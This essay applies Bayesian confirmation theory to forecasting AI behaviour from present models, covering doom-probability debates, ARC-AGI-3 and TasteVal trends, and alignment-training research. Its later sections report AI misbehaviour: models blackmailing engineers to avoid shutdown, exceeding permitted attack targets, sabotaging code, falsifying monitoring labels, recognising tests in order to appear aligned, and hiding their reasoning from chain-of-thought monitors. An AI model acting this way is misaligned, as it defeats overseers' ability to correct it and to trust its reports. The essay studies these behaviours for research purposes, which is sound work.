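The conditional part loses probability in every row, and it loses twice as much when the present model is irrelevant to its successor as when it is a good guide. So its fall can't show that present models are no evidence about future ones. As with the two weather forecasters, what matters is how probable h is if e is true and if e is false. Those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.33 in the first row, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.25 and 0.67 in the third. The test doesn't show which row is right, because each person's prior already determined which row they use.

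### Two ways to extend the same record

The ratio result is a bigger problem. Suppose the present model deceived its users in the test. One hypothesis is that the tendency carries over to all successors. Another is that it lasts only until models pass some level of ability that no existing model has reached. Both hypotheses entail the test result, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Testing every other existing model won't change those odds either.

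The developer still learned something from the first test. Suppose someone gave a probability of 0.3 to each of these hypotheses and 0.4 to the view that no model ever deceives its users in this test, and suppose the next model will exceed the level in question. The failure refutes the third view and raises the other two to 0.5 each, so the probability that the next model will deceive its users rises from 0.3 to 0.5. It then stays at 0.5, however many more times the developer tests its existing models.

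The law about violet swans was easy to dismiss as made up to fit the sightings, but rival extrapolations about AI often have a reason behind them. A model might mislead its users because it misunderstands what they want, in which case a more able model would stop. Or a model might be honest because it can't keep a lie consistent, in which case a more able one might start lying. Neither explanation is contrived, so a Bayesian can't justify giving either one a tiny prior, as most people would give the violet law.

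### An essay on unprecedented catastrophes

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this argument about the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its author isn't a Popperian and generally favors putting numbers on uncertainty. According to the essay, the evidence wouldn't determine the probability even for a reasoner with perfect logic and unlimited computing power.

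The author calls a probability *canonical* if reasonable scientific frameworks all arrive at about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and routine observations bear directly on the risk. The author argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because another year without one fits a theory that predicts disaster as well as one that predicts safety. The Bayes factor between the two theories therefore stays close to 1, and the answer depends on the prior.

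A preference for simpler theories wouldn't settle it. The author compares frameworks to programming languages, since a program that is short in one may be long in another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable about an asteroid that grants immortality. Disaster through misaligned goals may be simple to describe in Yudkowsky's terms and complicated in Bostrom's, so a preference for simplicity counts against each man's forecast when it is stated in the other's terms. The author uses the two men as illustrations and doesn't claim to state their full positions. Gemes's content parts had the same difficulty, because they changed with the vocabulary.

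The essay also describes evidence that moves people's opinions in opposite directions. Suppose a new model finds a large number of zero-day exploits, ways of attacking software through flaws its makers don't know about. Someone who thinks AI's abilities are outrunning human control will consider disaster more likely. Someone else may consider it less likely, because they expect the warning to push governments into regulating AI in time. The author concludes that more data could leave their disagreement as wide as before, or widen it.

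A commenter objected that the question of AI doom is connected to other things we know. Intelligent aliens who saw a Moon-sized meteor heading for their planet could predict the result from physics and geology, even if no meteor had ever hit it before. Similarly, the commenter argued, people can learn a lot about AI from what they already know of algorithms, economics and geopolitics. People who disagree about doom argue about models of how the world works, and everyday evidence bears on those models.

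The author replied that the aliens agree about the mechanism and only need to measure it, whereas the dispute about AI is over the mechanism itself. A large amount of data helps to decide between rival theories only if they gave it different probabilities.

That is correct as a statement about Bayes's theorem, but it doesn't show that the rival theories about AI predict the same things. Both theories in the zero-day example make further predictions. If the discovery was going to push governments into regulating AI, then regulation should follow, and its absence would count against the optimist's theory. The author's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't settle the question is also too strong. If a theory gave every year a 10% chance of catastrophe, the probability of twenty years without one would be only 0.12. (This ignores the fact that a catastrophe might leave nobody to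 record it.) The claim holds only for a theory in which the catastrophe comes after some threshold that nobody has crossed.

As a way out, the author proposes that rivals agree beforehand on an observable step that must come before a catastrophe, and on what it would mean if it happened. One suggested step is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. The proposal seems the most useful part of the essay, because it amounts to finding an e to which the two theories give different probabilities, as the ratio result requires.

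The author also objects to the hypothesis, because some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite record can confirm that a loss is permanent. This is a good reason to forecast something narrower, such as whether a model released by a certain date will deceive its users in a particular test.

### Explanations instead of numbers

Critical rationalists, as followers of Popper call themselves, would rather not give a probability at all. In a 2024 debate on the question, Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who fears that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, asked Masrani and Chugg for their probabilities of doom. Chugg answered that any figure he gave would rest on a hunch and change from day to day, and that they would do better to discuss what they disagreed about. Masrani said he refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs,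 because numbers lead people to compare things they shouldn't. He was willing to say how strongly he believed something, and he put doom from superintelligence in the same category as the Rapture.

Chugg accepted probability estimates for asteroid disasters, since astronomers have both counts of asteroids and a physical explanation of how they move. He rejected such estimates for nuclear war because nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. The LessWrong author makes nearly the same distinction for a different reason.

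Masrani and Chugg are right that explanations can help settle disagreements here in a way that numbers can't. If one person puts the chance of doom at 15% and another puts it at 2%, comparing the figures won't tell them who is right, but asking why a model deceives its users might. If it does so because training rewarded it for pleasing them, changing the rewards should change the behaviour in models of any ability. If deception comes from skill at planning, it should get worse as planning improves. People can test both predictions on current models.

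Someone who refuses to give a number still faces the problem of rival extrapolations, because two explanations can agree about every model so far and disagree about the next one, with neither refuted. Refusing also doesn't mean denying that evidence can make a disaster more likely. Shapira asked Masrani whether he would still have called humanity's future solid on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani said he wouldn't have. He distinguishes such a feeling from a probability. But if news of a blockade gives someone more reason to fear a war that hasn't started, then evidence has supported a claim that goes beyond it, and he and Shapira disagree about how precisely to measure the fear.

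### How a series of models could move the odds

Hypotheses that make the same prediction about the present model may differ in their predictions about a series of models. Suppose a developer has four models of increasing ability and runs the same test ten times on each. One hypothesis, "it carries over", gives every model a 50% chance of deceiving its users in each run. The other, "it fades", gives chances of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, from the least able model to the most able. Someone initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and each model then deceives its users in five of its ten runs.

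| Model | Expected if it carries over | Expected if it fades | Observed | Odds in favour of "it carries over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 5 | 27 to 1 |

The first model leaves the odds unchanged, as the ratio result requires. The second barely moves them, because ten runs are too few to distinguish 50% from 40%. Most of the change comes from the fourth model, for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. If the results had been five, four, three and two, the odds would have ended at about 19 to 1 in favour of "it fades". So observations of existing models can support either claim about the trend.

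Observations of present models can't rule out a change that comes later. On a third hypothesis, the late change, all four models have a 50% chance of deceiving and every later model has none. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% for "it carries over", 40% for "it fades" and 20% for the late change. After five deceptions from each model, the probabilities are 65%, 2% and 33%. The evidence has nearly eliminated "it fades", but "it carries over" is still exactly twice as probable as the late change.

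Those two hypotheses can't be separated before the fifth model arrives unless someone explains why the change would happen. Suppose the explanation is that models stop deceiving users once they understand instructions well enough. A developer can then measure how well each of the four models understands instructions and check whether deception falls as understanding improves. A hypothesis that gives a reason for the change is harder to dismiss than the violet law, but it also makes more predictions about present models.

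### A test that models failed in March

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve interactive environments without being told the rules or the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the environments and that the leading AI models scored under 1%.

At that point the score fitted "models like these can't learn unfamiliar tasks" and "models a few months from now will learn them" equally well. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model. By mid-November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an updated version had become the first to reach 100%. Anyone who had inferred from the March score that the next few models would also fail would have been wrong within six months.

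The size of the improvement depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and determines, for example, what the model can carry forward from one step to the next. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the second figure. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score in November also needed a special set-up. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

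The claim that "the model can solve these environments" goes beyond the observation, which is a score in a particular set-up. Anyone making a prediction about a successor therefore has to specify the set-up. With OpenAI's harness, scores had almost no room to improve after September, so a later score couldn't show whether progress had continued. On the standard harness, the score rose by 7.6 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

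An older test, ARC-AGI-2, has a similar history. According to Faisal, the winning score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. These two cases give some reason to doubt that a low score on a new test of this kind will last, but they are much weaker evidence about tests of other kinds.

### A trend that changed speed

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide a longer series in *TasteVal*, which measures how well AI models choose experiments. In eight AI research tasks, the tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. A model that reaches a given score in half the expert's computing time has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

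The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and about every 3 months after that. It rose roughly 85-fold from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At one doubling every 14 months, that rise would have taken about seven and a half years.

The predictions "it will keep doubling every 14 months" and "it will soon speed up" both fitted the data up to December 2025, so only their prior probabilities could favour one over the other. Results from the next models distinguished them within a year. A single trend line now fits the data noticeably worse than two lines with a break between them.

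The same problem now arises for the new trend. The results so far fit both continued doubling every 3 months and a slowdown next year. Even if the trend continues, its speed is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months. Over one more year, the shorter doubling time would produce a rise of about 130-fold and the longer one a rise of about 5-fold.

The trend people extrapolate also depends on what they measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. By that measure, the models' performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. Someone extrapolating from it would expect steady progress rather than the explosion in research ability projected from the first measure.

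Models rank even lower on a different test of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn say their own tasks leave out choosing which problems are worth solving. If that skill improves more slowly than the skills they test, their trend would overstate how fast AI could take over research.

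Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into existing forecasting models. In one, the median date for AI that far surpasses humans moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, and they list three assumptions behind it: the trend continues, the skills they didn't measure improve as fast as the ones they did, and an AI model's multiplier, relative to its general ability, grows as fast in real AI research as it did on their tasks. Those tasks ran on a single processor with quick and reliable scoring. The new date depends on all three assumptions, and the observations don't establish any of them.

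People can test such assumptions, though. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, because researchers at the frontier rarely have a clean measure of success. A newer model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both lost a little over half, so the newer model was still eight to ten times as efficient as the older one. This is the expected result if the multiplier's growth transfers to messier work but its size doesn't. The evidence is weak, because it covers only two models and four tasks.

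Jaffe and Sherburn also suggest why the trend might stop. They sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none that contained an essentially new idea. Most of the gains came from tuning and combining known methods. If further progress needs new ideas, it may slow down. The trend would then resemble a law that holds only up to a certain country, except that here a mechanism would explain the limit. The human experts' submissions contained no essentially new ideas either, so this isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to machines.

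### What carries over from training

The closest evidence on deception comes from attempts to train bad behaviour out of models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which some of Anthropic's models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They think the models did this because earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and its effects didn't carry over to situations in which a model could use tools and act on its own.

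They first tried training a model on scenarios much like the tests, with responses in which it refused to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the model's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a very different set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with a small fraction of the text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour than the models trained on imitations of the tests.

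Two models could look equally good on the original tests and differ elsewhere. A good score would be expected whether the training fixed the tested behaviour or improved the model's conduct in general, so the score can't show which happened. Kutasov and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at situations unlike the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on imitations of the tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

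*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reported in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over and others didn't, and they experimented mainly on older and smaller models. But Lindsey's report counts against assuming that a method which generalised in May will keep doing so.

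All of this concerns whether behaviour carries over between situations in the same model. Whether it also carries over to a more capable model is a separate question. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. They also say that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale, and that current techniques may become less effective as models become more capable.

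In one recent case, a tendency didn't carry over from a model to its successor. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI. If e is the first model's failure and h is the second's, e was true and h was false. Someone who expected OpenAI to fix the faults it had exposed would have predicted this.

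A broader tendency may persist while a particular one disappears. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. "The next model will misbehave on this test" and "the next model will misbehave somewhere" are different hypotheses, and training against the test may make the first less probable without much affecting the probability of the second.

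The inference from present models to future ones is even weaker when models suspect they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned because it had recognised Anthropic's tests.

The methods of observation may not carry over either. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be deceptive or honest, and the monitor never flags an honest model. If the monitor flags 80% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 50% to 17%. If it flags only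 30%, the probability falls only to 41%.
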